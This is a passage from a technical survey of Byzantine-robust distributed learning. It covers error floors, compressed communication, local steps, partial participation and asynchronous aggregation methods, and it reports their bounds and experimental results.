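Training takes far fewer rounds if the trusted loss has nearly the same curvature as the honest average. With $m$ trusted samples from the same distribution as the workers' data, the number of rounds can fall by up to a factor of order $\sqrt m$, or about 100 for 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method requires a strongly convex loss, so the result does not cover neural networks.

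The error floor remains of the same order, because the correction still relies on an aggregate that Byzantine workers can bias. In a logistic regression test on MNIST with 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker using the A Little Is Enough attack, the training loss levelled off above its minimum. An accelerated version reduces the number of rounds further in some settings but tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

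### Tight rates with noise and unlike data

In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues gave the first full analysis of κ-robust rules with both minibatch noise and unlike data, under $(G,B)$ heterogeneity. With a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, the stationarity error is at most of the order shown here, leaving out the smoothness constant.

| Workers send | Part that shrinks | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh gradients | $\dfrac{\Delta+\sigma^2}{(1-\kappa B^2)\sqrt T}$ | $\dfrac{\kappa(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$ |
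| Momentum | $\dfrac{\Delta+(1+\kappa)\sigma^2}{(1-\kappa B^2)\sqrt T}$ | $\dfrac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$ |

Momentum removes the $\sigma^2$ term from the error floor but leaves the part caused by differences in workers' data, and it doesn't speed up convergence. The same holds under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. The loss then approaches its floor at rate $1/T$, and the floor with momentum becomes $\kappa G^2/(\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$.

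The constants are less favourable to momentum. The proof for momentum requires $\kappa B^2<1/56$, so for trimmed mean with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, $B^2$ must be below 0.005. With $B=0$, the proved floor is $56\kappa G^2$ with momentum, while without momentum it approaches $\kappa(G^2+\sigma^2)$ as the step size shrinks. Momentum therefore lowers the proved floor only if $\sigma^2$ is more than 55 times $G^2$. Momentum helped in all the noisy experiments, so this condition reflects a loose proof more than a weakness of the method.

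To show that the floor is tight, Ruan and colleagues apply the biased rule described earlier to two honest workers, with no Byzantine workers present. The workers' gradients are $\mu x+e(x)$ and $\mu x-e(x)$, so the honest gradient is $\mu x$ and the spread, the average squared difference from it, is $e(x)^2$. The rule subtracts $\sqrt\kappa$ times half the difference between the two vectors from their mean, so it returns $\mu x-\sqrt\kappa\,e(x)$. Its squared error is $\kappa e(x)^2$, or $\kappa$ times the spread, which is the most that κ-robustness allows.

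Training comes to rest where $\mu x=\sqrt\kappa\,e(x)$. The constants in the paper make $e(x)=\frac{\sqrt3}{2}B\mu x+\frac G2$, and the resulting lower bound stays below $7\kappa G^2$ as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, while the upper bound grows without limit. A different choice closes this gap:

$$e(x)=\sqrt\kappa\,B^2\mu x+\sqrt{1-\kappa B^2}\;G.$$

This also satisfies the heterogeneity condition, and at the resting point

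$$(\mu x)^2=\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

which is exactly the floor for gradient descent with exact gradients. Momentum makes no difference, because at a resting point each worker's running average equals its current gradient.

Without momentum, the paper's lower bound on the noise floor stays below $\kappa\sigma^2$ as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, so it matches the order of the upper bound only when $\kappa B^2$ is not close to 1.

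No server would use the rule in this construction. The result shows that κ-robustness alone does not guarantee a smaller floor, though trimmed mean and Krum may still have smaller floors. The bound of order $bG^2/(n-(2+B^2)b)$ holds for every method, but it is lower than $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ whenever $\kappa$ is above its minimum.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the two sources of error separately. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and controlled how much the workers' class proportions differed. The first two tests included no attacks.

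- **Very different data, minibatches of 64:** momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging with momentum.
- **Similar data, minibatches of one:** training without momentum did much worse than the same baseline, while training with momentum nearly matched it.

When the workers had very different data, 4 of the 17 were Byzantine, and each minibatch held one example, momentum helped against wrong labels and reversed gradients, as it had against the A Little Is Enough attack. In every case, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, training still did worse than it did when averaging only the honest workers.

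## Compressed messages and variance reduction, 2018–2026

Most of the methods so far have each worker send a full vector of $d$ numbers in every round. At 32 bits per number, that is 44 megabytes for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and 288 gigabytes for a model with 72 billion. Workers can shorten their messages in several ways:

- Random selection, or Rand-$k$, keeps $k$ coordinates chosen at random and multiplies them by $d/k$, so that the result is correct on average.
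- Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values. This usually loses less, but the result is biased.
- Quantisation rounds every number to one of a few levels.
- Sign compression sends one bit per coordinate, for plus or minus.

Averaging many honest messages cancels much of the random error that compression adds. Robust aggregation rules are more sensitive to this error, because their own error can grow with the spread of the honest messages, and compression widens that spread.

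### How compression gives attackers cover

Suppose each worker keeps 1% of its coordinates at random. A coordinate $g_j$ survives with probability 0.01 and then becomes $100g_j$, so its expected square is $0.01\times(100g_j)^2=100g_j^2$. The squared length of the whole vector grows a hundredfold in expectation. In general, the compressed vector $Q(g)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\lVert Q(g)-g\rVert^2=\left(\frac dk-1\right)\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

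which is $99\lVert g\rVert^2$ here.

If all honest workers hold the same exact gradient $g$ but choose their coordinates independently, their spread rises from zero to about $99\lVert g\rVert^2$. A κ-robust rule may then have a squared error of $99\kappa\lVert g\rVert^2$, and the update is certain to point downhill only if this error is less than $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Even with the smallest possible $\kappa$, $b/(n-2b)$, this condition holds only if fewer than one worker in 101 is Byzantine. Compression also amplifies minibatch noise by a factor of 100, which increases the spread further.

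Coordinate-wise aggregation rules can fail on sparse messages even without an attack. When 17 workers each keep 1% of their coordinates, nearly every coordinate has at most two nonzero values. The median is then zero and the model doesn't move. The trimmed mean is also zero if it discards four values at each end.

### One vote per coordinate

An early method avoids amplification by giving every message the same magnitude. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), each worker sends only the signs of its gradient. The server returns the majority sign for each coordinate, and every parameter moves by a fixed amount in the opposite direction. Messages in both directions use 32 times fewer bits than with full-precision numbers.

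A Byzantine worker has one vote per coordinate, however large its forged gradient is. In the seven-worker example, the forged vector $(-39,-26)$ becomes $(-1,-1)$ and is outvoted five to one in the first coordinate, where one honest worker has a zero, and six to one in the second.

The convergence theorem covers $T$ steps in which every worker uses a minibatch of $T$ examples. Let $s$ be the vector of noise levels per coordinate for a single example, $\ell$ the vector of smoothness constants per coordinate, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ the sum of absolute values. Then

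$$\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert_1\right)^2\le\frac4T\left(\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\cdot\frac{\lVert s\rVert_1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\lVert\ell\rVert_1\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. Byzantine workers multiply the noise term inside the bracket by 1.25 if they make up a tenth of all workers, and by 5 if they make up two fifths. There is no error floor.

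This result holds only for "blind" attackers, who may rescale their own gradient or flip its signs but must choose the change before seeing the gradient. Near a stationary point, a worker that reverses its own noisy gradient votes almost at random, but an attacker who knows the true gradient can vote the wrong way every time. If the noise is normal, the minibatch size is fixed and a tenth of the workers attack this way, the vote goes the wrong way wherever the true gradient is smaller than about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise. Training then stalls at a squared gradient norm of about $0.02\sigma^2$, or 1.9 for $\sigma=10$.

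The theorem also assumes that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. With an odd number of voters and no zeros, the majority sign is the sign of the median, which can differ from the sign of the mean when the noise is skewed. In the paper's example, a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and $-1$ otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but each vote is negative with probability 0.9.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the method at a scale few later compression papers matched. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using seven cloud machines with one GPU each. The model still learned when three of the seven machines sent reversed signs, although the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. In runs without attackers on 7 to 15 machines, majority voting cut training time by about 25% but slightly lowered test accuracy. Communication was often four times faster than with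 a standard library, well short of the theoretical factor of 32.

### Compressing changes instead of gradients

Later methods keep information about the size of the gradient and compress only its change from one step to the next, which is smaller. If the loss is $L$-smooth, a step of size $\gamma$ along a vector $a$ changes the gradient by at most $L\gamma\lVert a\rVert$. Keeping 1% of the coordinates of this change adds noise of at most $99L^2\gamma^2\lVert a\rVert^2$. For $L\gamma=0.01$, this bound is about $0.01\lVert a\rVert^2$, ten thousand times smaller than the bound for compressing a gradient as long as $a$.

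Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, built the method Byz-VR-MARINA on this idea. One round goes as follows:

1. The server broadcasts its current gradient estimate $a^t$ and the result of a coin toss, which comes up heads with a small probability $p$.
2. Every worker updates its copy of the model to $x^{t+1}=x^t-\gamma a^t$.
3. On heads, each honest worker computes the gradient over all its data and sends it uncompressed.
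4. On tails, each honest worker draws a minibatch and computes its gradient at both $x^{t+1}$ and $x^t$. It compresses the difference and sends it, and the server adds $a^t$.
5. The server applies a robust rule to the $n$ resulting vectors to obtain $a^{t+1}$.

Full gradients are necessary because each tails round builds on the previous estimate, so errors accumulate until a heads round clears them. Gorbunov and colleagues set $p$ to the smaller of $k/d$ and the minibatch's share of a worker's data. If both are 1%, workers send full vectors in one round in a hundred, which roughly doubles the average traffic. The server can expel any worker that sends more than $k$ coordinates in a tails round.

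### Why variance reduction removes cover

Taking the difference between gradients on the same minibatch also removes sampling noise, whether or not the worker compresses the result. For example, if the loss on a data point $z$ is $(x-z)^2/2$, its gradient $x-z$ depends on the point drawn. But the difference between the gradients at $x^{t+1}$ and $x^t$ is $x^{t+1}-x^t$ for every $z$, so all honest workers report the same number.

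For other losses, the remaining noise is proportional to the distance the model has just moved. When workers hold identical data, their vectors are therefore identical on heads and differ only slightly on tails. As training approaches a stationary point and the steps get shorter, an attacker can deviate less and less from the honest vectors without being detected. With momentum and a fixed $\beta$, the amount of noise instead stays the same until the end of the run.

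Combining variance reduction with a robust rule is not enough to give a good rate. Byrd-SAGA, a 2020 method for strongly convex losses, paired the geometric median with the variance-reduction method SAGA. Its guaranteed rate was worse than that of SAGA on a single machine, even with no Byzantine workers, because SAGA's analysis depends on unbiased estimates and robust rules are biased. The estimator in Byz-VR-MARINA is already biased, so a robust rule disrupts its analysis less.

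For nonconvex losses with $B=0$, and with an exact gradient at the start, Byz-VR-MARINA has the guarantee

$$\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f_H(\hat x)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\gamma T}+\frac{24\,c\,\delta\,G^2}{p},$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point from the run and $c$ is the constant in the rule's error bound. The first term shrinks like $1/T$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt T$, because occasional passes over all the data have removed the sampling noise. With identical data there is no floor. With unlike data, $p=0.01$ makes the floor a hundred times larger than the best possible order, $\delta G^2$.

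The step size in the theorem is also very small. For 100 workers with identical data, 10 of them Byzantine, $c=1$ and 1% compression, it must be about 1,500 times smaller than without compression, even if workers compute every difference on all their data. The guarantee then requires about 1,500 times as many rounds, each with 2% of the traffic, so by these bounds compression would increase total traffic thirtyfold.

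### Removing the uncompressed rounds

In a tails round, every worker's vector contains the server's previous estimate $a^t$, which Byzantine workers have influenced. In *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023) instead use each compressed difference to update that worker's own previous estimate. This change removes the factor $1/p$ from the error floor and, when $B>0$, raises the share of Byzantine workers that the method provably tolerates by a factor of order $1/p$.

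Their main method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also removes the uncompressed messages. Each worker keeps its own gradient estimate $h_i$ and a copy $v_i$ of what the server has received so far. It sends

$$Q\left(h_i^{t+1}-h_i^t-\theta\,(v_i^t-h_i^t)\right),$$

and both sides add this message to $v_i$. The message contains the latest change in the estimate plus a fraction $\theta$ of the correction still outstanding. In expectation, the gap between $v_i$ and $h_i$ shrinks by the factor $1-\theta$ per round, so workers never need to send a full vector to clear it.

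Workers still compute a gradient over all their data in a fraction $p$ of rounds, but they compress the message. In the 100-worker example, with exact gradients in every round, the step size must be about 400 times smaller than without compression. Since each message is a hundredth of the usual length, not counting the coordinates' positions, the bound on total traffic is about four times the bound without compression.

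### Error feedback

The methods in the last three subsections require compression that is correct on average, which rules out Top-$k$. Suppose a worker's gradient stays at $(3,2)$ and it can send only one coordinate per round. Plain Top-1 sends the 3 every time, so the second parameter is never updated.

Error feedback solves this by compressing the difference between the gradient and the server's copy of it. The copy starts at $(0,0)$. The worker first sends the 3, which makes the copy $(3,0)$. The remaining difference is $(0,2)$, so the worker sends the 2 next, which makes the copy exact.

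Rammal and colleagues combined EF21 with robust aggregation in Byz-EF21, and a second version also compresses the server's messages to the workers. The analysis requires each worker to compute a full gradient in every round. The error floor is of order $(c\delta+\sqrt{c\delta})G^2$, which is much larger than $c\delta G^2$ when few workers are Byzantine. For example, it is eleven times as large when $c\delta=0.01$.

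### The same coordinates for every worker

Another way to limit compression noise is to have all workers keep the same coordinates. Let $\bar g$ be the mean of the honest gradients and $S$ their average squared distance from it. When many honest workers choose coordinates independently, their compressed vectors have an expected spread of about

$$\frac dk\,S+\left(\frac dk-1\right)\lVert\bar g\rVert^2.$$

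If the workers share one random choice, the second term vanishes. Workers with identical exact gradients then send the same message, and any κ-robust rule returns it.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) describes the algorithm RoSDHB. In each round, the server picks $k$ coordinates, and each worker sends only those entries of its gradient. The server then updates a separate running average for each worker and applies a robust aggregation rule to the averages. Keeping separate averages preserves the information about which worker sent what, which is lost when momentum is applied after aggregation.

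Momentum reduces the remaining factor $d/k$. In the long run, it limits the spread to about $(1-\beta)d/k+\beta$ times $S$. When $k$ is 1% of $d$, this multiplier is 100 for $\beta=0$, 10.9 for $\beta=0.9$ and 1.99 for $\beta=0.99$. The error floor is therefore of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, the same as without compression.

Workers using RoSDHB store two vectors of length $d$ instead of the four in Byz-DASHA-PAGE, and don't need to send the positions of their coordinates. The server stores $2(n+1)d$ numbers in both methods. For 100 workers and a billion parameters at 32 bits each, that is about 800 gigabytes.

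The part of the bound that shrinks as $T$ grows is of order $(d/k)/T$, so keeping 1% of the coordinates can take a hundred times as many rounds, which would cancel the reduction in communication per round. The constants are much worse than those for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, since the proof requires a step size of at most $k/(23{,}200\,dL)$. The theory also assumes full gradients.

### Removing the full gradients

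Byz-DM21, also from AISTATS 2026, works with ordinary minibatches. Each worker computes a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. It sends the result using error feedback, usually with Top-$k$ compression.

The second average makes the vector change more smoothly, so there is less to compress in each round. For $\beta=0.9$, gradient noise changes a single running average by about $0.0105\sigma^2$ per round in squared length, and the double average by only about $0.0003\sigma^2$. However, the double average is about twice as out of date.

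*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* proves that the stationarity error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ towards a floor of order $\kappa G^2$. The degree of compression appears only in terms that shrink faster, so its effect becomes negligible in a long enough run. A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, uses the corrected momentum from 2021 for the first average and reaches a $T^{-2/3}$ rate.

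The table assumes $B=0$ and omits constants. Except for signSGD, the rates are for the squared gradient norm.

| Method | Part that shrinks | Error floor | Full gradients | Each worker sends per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| signSGD with majority vote | $1/T$, with minibatches of size $T$ | none against blind attackers | no | $d$ bits |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | $1/T$ | $c\delta G^2/p$ | occasionally | $k$ values and positions, sometimes all $d$ values |
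| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | $1/T$ | $c\delta G^2$ | occasionally | $k$ values and positions |
| Byz-EF21 | $1/T$ | $(c\delta+\sqrt{c\delta})G^2$ | every round | $k$ values and positions |
| RoSDHB | $(d/k)/T$ | $\kappa G^2$ | every round | $k$ values |
| Byz-DM21 | $1/\sqrt T$ | $\kappa G^2$ | no | $k$ values and positions |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | $T^{-2/3}$ | $\kappa G^2$ | no | $k$ values and positions |

In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use extra computation to reduce the error floor caused by differences between workers' data. They give every worker the whole dataset, split into $n$ parts, and in each round assign each worker $r$ parts at random. The worker averages the gradients on those parts and, in one version, compresses the result. With 100 workers and $r=10$, averaging before compression makes the expected squared differences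 between honest workers' vectors about eleven times smaller, for ten times the computation. Giving every worker the whole dataset is possible for a company training on its own data, but not for hospitals that cannot share theirs.

### The 2026 experiments

Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE on MNIST, using a network with 12,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with 11 million. Ten honest workers with moderately different data trained alongside up to nine Byzantine workers on MNIST and up to five on CIFAR-10. The server used trimmed mean, and the attacks were A Little Is Enough and the one from *Fall of Empires*.

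Under the latter attack, with one or three Byzantine workers, RoSDHB exceeded 92.5% accuracy on MNIST when workers sent at most a tenth of their coordinates, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB exceeded 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 44%. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 300 rounds with minibatches of 128, or fewer than eight passes over the data, so some of this gap may reflect faster training rather than greater robustness. The theory also does not cover these runs, because it requires full gradients rather than minibatches.

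The main experiments with Byz-DM21 were smaller still, using logistic regression on a9a, a dataset with 123 input features, and 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. Workers sent a tenth of their coordinates. The attacks were reversed gradients, wrong labels and the two from 2019. Both versions of the method reached a low training loss faster than the alternatives, and Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated considerably. But Byz-DM21 used Top-$k$ while Byz-VR-MARINA used random selection, so the compressor may explain part of the difference. Further tests used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

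The model trained in the Covenant run had 72 billion parameters, about 6,500 times as many as the ResNet-18 in these tests. The tests also used mild compression. On CIFAR-10, workers using RoSDHB sent at least a quarter of their coordinates, which multiplies the squared norm by at most four, whereas sending 1% multiplies it by a hundred.

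## Local steps, absent workers and late updates, 2018–2026

The guarantees so far assume that every worker computes its message at the current parameters and sends it before the server takes the next step. Few large systems work this way. Phones and home computers take several training steps between messages to reduce traffic, many are often offline, and slow ones send their updates after the server has changed the parameters. Byzantine workers can exploit each of these differences, and a robust aggregation rule alone doesn't prevent it.

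### Local steps

In federated averaging, the server sends out its model, each worker takes $K$ gradient steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting changes. The robust version replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule.

If workers hold different data, their models drift apart between reports. Suppose two honest workers have the losses $(x-1)^2/2$ and $(x+1)^2/2$ and start at 0 with step size 0.1. After one step they are at $0.1$ and $-0.1$, and after ten steps at $0.65$ and $-0.65$. The average squared spread grows from 0.01 to 0.42, and the squared error that κ-robustness allows grows in proportion.

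Drift can also bias the average of the honest workers' models. Suppose one honest worker's loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, and another's has curvature 3 and its minimum at 4. Their average loss is lowest at 3, but if both workers train all the way to their own minimum before reporting, the average of their models is 2.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first analysis of Byzantine-resilient SGD with local steps. Their server filters outliers with a method from high-dimensional statistics and tolerates Byzantine workers as long as they make up less than a quarter of those reporting. With $T$ counting local steps and $\zeta$ limiting each worker's difference from the average gradient, the bound on the stationarity error includes the terms

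$$\frac{16KL\Delta}{T}+\frac92\left(11K\sigma^2+36K\zeta^2\right).$$

The first term depends on $T/K$, the number of communication rounds. Under this bound, ten local steps per round multiply the computation by ten without reducing the number of rounds. The other terms form a floor that grows with $K$ and remains even if no worker is Byzantine. For $K=10$, the floor is about $500\sigma^2+1{,}600\zeta^2$. Byzantine workers add a noise term that also grows with the ratio of parameters to reporting workers, so for a large neural network the guarantee is meaningful only with exact gradients.

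Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, showed that the floor need not grow with $K$. They make each local step about $K$ times shorter, so that a worker's $K$ steps together cover roughly the distance of one ordinary step. The worker then computes all its gradients near the same point, and its update is close to an average of $K$ minibatch gradients, with noise variance $\sigma^2/K$. For a κ-robust rule the floor is

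$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right),$$

and the effect of drift on the honest average appears only in a term that shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$, where $T$ now counts rounds. With $\sigma=10$ and $G=1$, the bracket falls from 106 for one local step to 16 for ten and 7 for a hundred. In tests on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

A minibatch $K$ times as large would reduce the noise by the same factor with the same number of gradients, so this bound doesn't favour local steps over large minibatches. Worker momentum could remove the noise term, but a phone that the server selects only a few times during the run has too few past gradients to average.

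### Preparing for the wrong number of attackers

With exact gradients, the number of local steps drops out of the floor. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove this while studying a server that prepares for $\hat b$ Byzantine workers when there are really $b$. If $\hat b\ge b$, the worst-case floor is at least

$$\frac{\hat b}{n-b-\hat b}\,G^2,$$

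and some rule achieves a floor of the same order. The proved upper bound is 7,560 times larger than the lower one, so the result settles only how the floor depends on $\hat b$, $b$ and $n$.

The proof of the lower bound uses an example in which every worker is honest. A group of $\hat b$ workers has one loss, and the other $n-\hat b$ share another with a different minimum. Since any $\hat b$ workers might be Byzantine, a κ-robust rule must return exactly the vector on which $n-\hat b$ workers agree. The smaller group therefore has no influence, although its data are genuine.

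If $\hat b<b$, training can diverge. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, using trimmed mean and 49 or 98 local steps per round. Byzantine workers sent random vectors, a crude attack. The table shows test accuracy.

| Byzantine workers prepared for | None present, very unlike data | None present, similar data | Four present, very unlike data | Four present, similar data |
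|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Setting the server to tolerate four attackers ($\hat b=4$) when there were none lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when the workers' data were very different, but by only about two when the data were similar. Setting $\hat b=3$ when there were four attackers ruined the model. With very different data and $\hat b=4$, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because the server was then trimming the attackers' random vectors instead of honest workers' vectors.

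### When only a sample of workers reports

Choosing $\hat b$ is harder when the server hears from a different sample of workers in each round, because the number of Byzantine workers in the sample varies. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 10 at random. The probability that at least half of the sample is Byzantine is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.0255.$$

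That is about 25 rounds in a run of 1,000, and the chance of a run with no such round is below one in a hundred billion. In about four of the 25, Byzantine workers form an outright majority. A single bad round can ruin the model, because the attackers can send vectors of any length.

A sample of 41 workers is always safe here, since at most 20 of them can be Byzantine. For larger populations, Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that keeps Byzantine workers below half in all $T$ rounds with probability $1-\eta$:

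$$\hat n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/\eta)}{D}\right\rceil+2,\qquad D=\frac12\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)},$$

where $q=b/n$. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, 1,000 rounds and $\eta=0.01$, this gives 60 workers, whether the population is a thousand or a million. They also prove that random samples smaller than this by more than a constant factor are too risky.

The aggregation rule must tolerate the largest number of Byzantine workers that a sample is likely to contain, so avoiding a Byzantine majority is only the minimum requirement. In one experiment, 15 of 150 workers were Byzantine and the server sampled 26 per round. The rule had to tolerate 11 Byzantine workers among the 26, or 42%, although only 10% of all workers were Byzantine. The proved $\kappa$ of trimmed mean is about 62 here, compared with 0.84 if all 150 workers report. Larger samples narrow this gap. In the example with a fifth of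 the workers Byzantine, a sample of 196 reduces the error floor to the same order as full participation, and sampling more workers improves only the constant.

These calculations assume the server chooses devices at random. If devices instead decide when to report, attackers can volunteer for every round and make up a much larger share of the sample than of the population.

### Clipping gradient differences

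Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that some samples will be bad and limit what a bad sample can do. They build on Byz-VR-MARINA, in which workers usually report how much their gradient has changed instead of the gradient itself:

1. In most rounds the server picks a small sample. Each honest worker in it computes a minibatch gradient at the new and the old parameters and sends the difference.
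2. The server shortens any difference that is longer than $2L\lVert x^{t+1}-x^t\rVert$.
3. It applies a robust rule to the clipped differences and adds the result to its previous gradient estimate.
4. With a small probability $p$, it instead asks a larger sample for full gradients and builds a new estimate from them.

Smoothness limits the gradient difference an honest worker sends to $L$ times the distance the model has moved, so without compression, clipping never affects honest workers. If the step size is $0.01/L$ and the aggregation rule's output never has a larger norm than its largest input, a sample made up entirely of Byzantine workers can change the gradient estimate by only about 2% of its norm.

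The occasional large rounds lack this protection, so honest workers must make up a majority of the participants. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, guaranteeing that majority takes at least 41 participants, each computing a gradient over all its data.

The stationarity error shrinks at the same rate as for Byz-VR-MARINA, towards a floor of the same order, but the permitted step size is small. The step size is about 290 times smaller than $1/L$ when 10 of the same 100 workers are sampled at a time, $p=0.1$, $c=1$ in the rule's error bound, and the rule is designed for 40% Byzantine workers.

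Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against an attack they designed, called shift-back. Byzantine workers follow the protocol until they make up a majority of the workers sampled in a round, and then all send the vector that returns the model to its starting point. With 5 Byzantine workers among 20 and four sampled per round, they have a majority in about one round in 31. This was enough to keep a logistic regression model near its starting point without clipping, but with clipping the model converged to the optimum.

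Variance reduction works poorly for neural networks, so the neural-network version of the method clips the differences between workers' momentum vectors and the server's previous estimate. This version has no convergence proof, but on MNIST it withstood the shift-back attack, which defeated the same rules without clipping.

### Stored momentum for absent workers

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, the server also protects against bad samples of workers by keeping every worker's latest momentum vector and applying the robust rule to all $n$ vectors in each round. The Byzantine share of the rule's input is therefore always $b/n$, even if every worker that reports in that round is Byzantine.

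Each worker reports with probability $p$. If $a$ is the weight on a fresh gradient $g_i^t$, the stored vector becomes

$$m_i^t=\begin{cases}(1-ap)\,m_i^{t-1}+a\,g_i^t & \text{if worker } i \text{ reports},\\ (1-ap)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

In expectation, this is ordinary momentum with weight $ap$ on the fresh gradient. Leaving an absent worker's vector unchanged would add variance, because the old average would then shrink only in the rounds that worker happens to join.

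The error floor is of order $c\delta G^2$, the same as when every worker reports. The main term that shrinks with training is of order $1/\sqrt{pT}$, where $p$ is the participation rate and $T$ is the number of rounds, so with 10% participation training takes ten times as many rounds but about the same total number of messages.

The proof requires $\delta<1/(60c(B^2+a(1-p)))$. For $c=1$, $B=0$ and $p=0.1$, a fifth of the workers can be Byzantine only if $a$ is below about 0.093. Each stored average then covers more than 100 rounds, in which the worker reports about 11 times. With $a=1$, fewer than 2% of the workers could be Byzantine. The theorem uses a smaller $a$ for longer noisy runs, so long runs can meet the condition.

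The method is hard to use with phones because every worker must take part in the first round and the server has to store one vector per worker. For a million phones training a ResNet-18, those vectors take up about 44 terabytes.

In the hardest test, 10 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and each worker had a 10% chance of reporting in any round. With these settings, only Byzantine workers report in about 8% of rounds. Federated averaging collapsed within the first pass over the data, even with centred clipping as the aggregation rule. Stored momentum reached the highest accuracy in most settings but did poorly with some other aggregation rules. Clipped differences remained stable but less accurate when workers held similar data, and sometimes failed badly when their data differed.

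### Late updates

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever a worker sends a gradient, without waiting for the slowest worker. The gradients it receives are therefore computed at different parameter values. With the loss $x^2/2$, a worker that starts computing at $x=10$ sends a gradient of 10. If the model has meanwhile reached $x=2$, the correct gradient is 2, so the slow worker looks like an attacker sending a gradient five times too large.

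Attackers can also gain influence by sending updates more often. If ten honest workers each send one update per second and one Byzantine worker sends a hundred, 91% of all updates come from the Byzantine worker.

Kardam, a 2018 method, checks each worker's latest gradient against its previous one. The server divides the size of the change between the two gradients by the distance between the parameters at which the worker computed them. For exact gradients, this ratio is at most $L$ if the loss is $L$-smooth, so the server rejects gradients with an unusually high ratio. If an honest worker's gradient falls from 10 to 2 while $x$ moves from 10 to 2, the ratio is 1, however late the gradient arrives.

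A worker that reverses its gradient reports $-10$ and then $-2$, which also gives a ratio of 1, so the ratio test alone catches erratic workers but not those that consistently follow the gradient of a wrong loss. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, note that Kardam guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point.

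Zeno++ (2020) relies on a clean dataset at the server. The server computes its own gradient on this dataset and accepts a worker's update only if it points in a sufficiently similar direction. The server checks each update separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. But it may reject updates from an honest worker whose data differ from its own. A later method by Yang and Li (2023) avoids the need for trusted data by collecting several updates before applying a robust rule, but this brings back some of the waiting of synchronous training.

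In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2024) account for workers' different speeds by weighting each worker by its number of updates. A worker that has contributed a hundred gradients can supply a much less noisy average than one that has contributed a single gradient. They aggregate with weighted versions of the robust rules, such as a weighted median, which has at most half the total weight on either side.

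The method achieves the best possible rate for convex losses, provided that Byzantine workers hold less than half of the total weight. The fast attacker in the example above holds 91%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Weighting workers by their number of updates makes good use of fast honest machines, but it also gives fast attackers more influence.

### Asynchronous training without a floor

In May 2026, Paul and colleagues proved convergence to stationary points for nonconvex losses with no buffer and no trusted data. Their method, FAR-SIGN, gives every worker a fixed list of directions and asks for the slope of the loss along them. In the simplest version the directions are the $d$ coordinate axes, so a worker reports individual entries of its gradient. The server keeps a running average $y_{ij}$ of worker $i$'s reports on coordinate $j$. When a new report $Y$ arrives, it does two things:

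1. It moves parameter $j$ by a fixed amount $\alpha_t$ in the direction opposite to the sign of $y_{ij}$.
2. It updates the average to $y_{ij}+\beta_t(Y-y_{ij})$.

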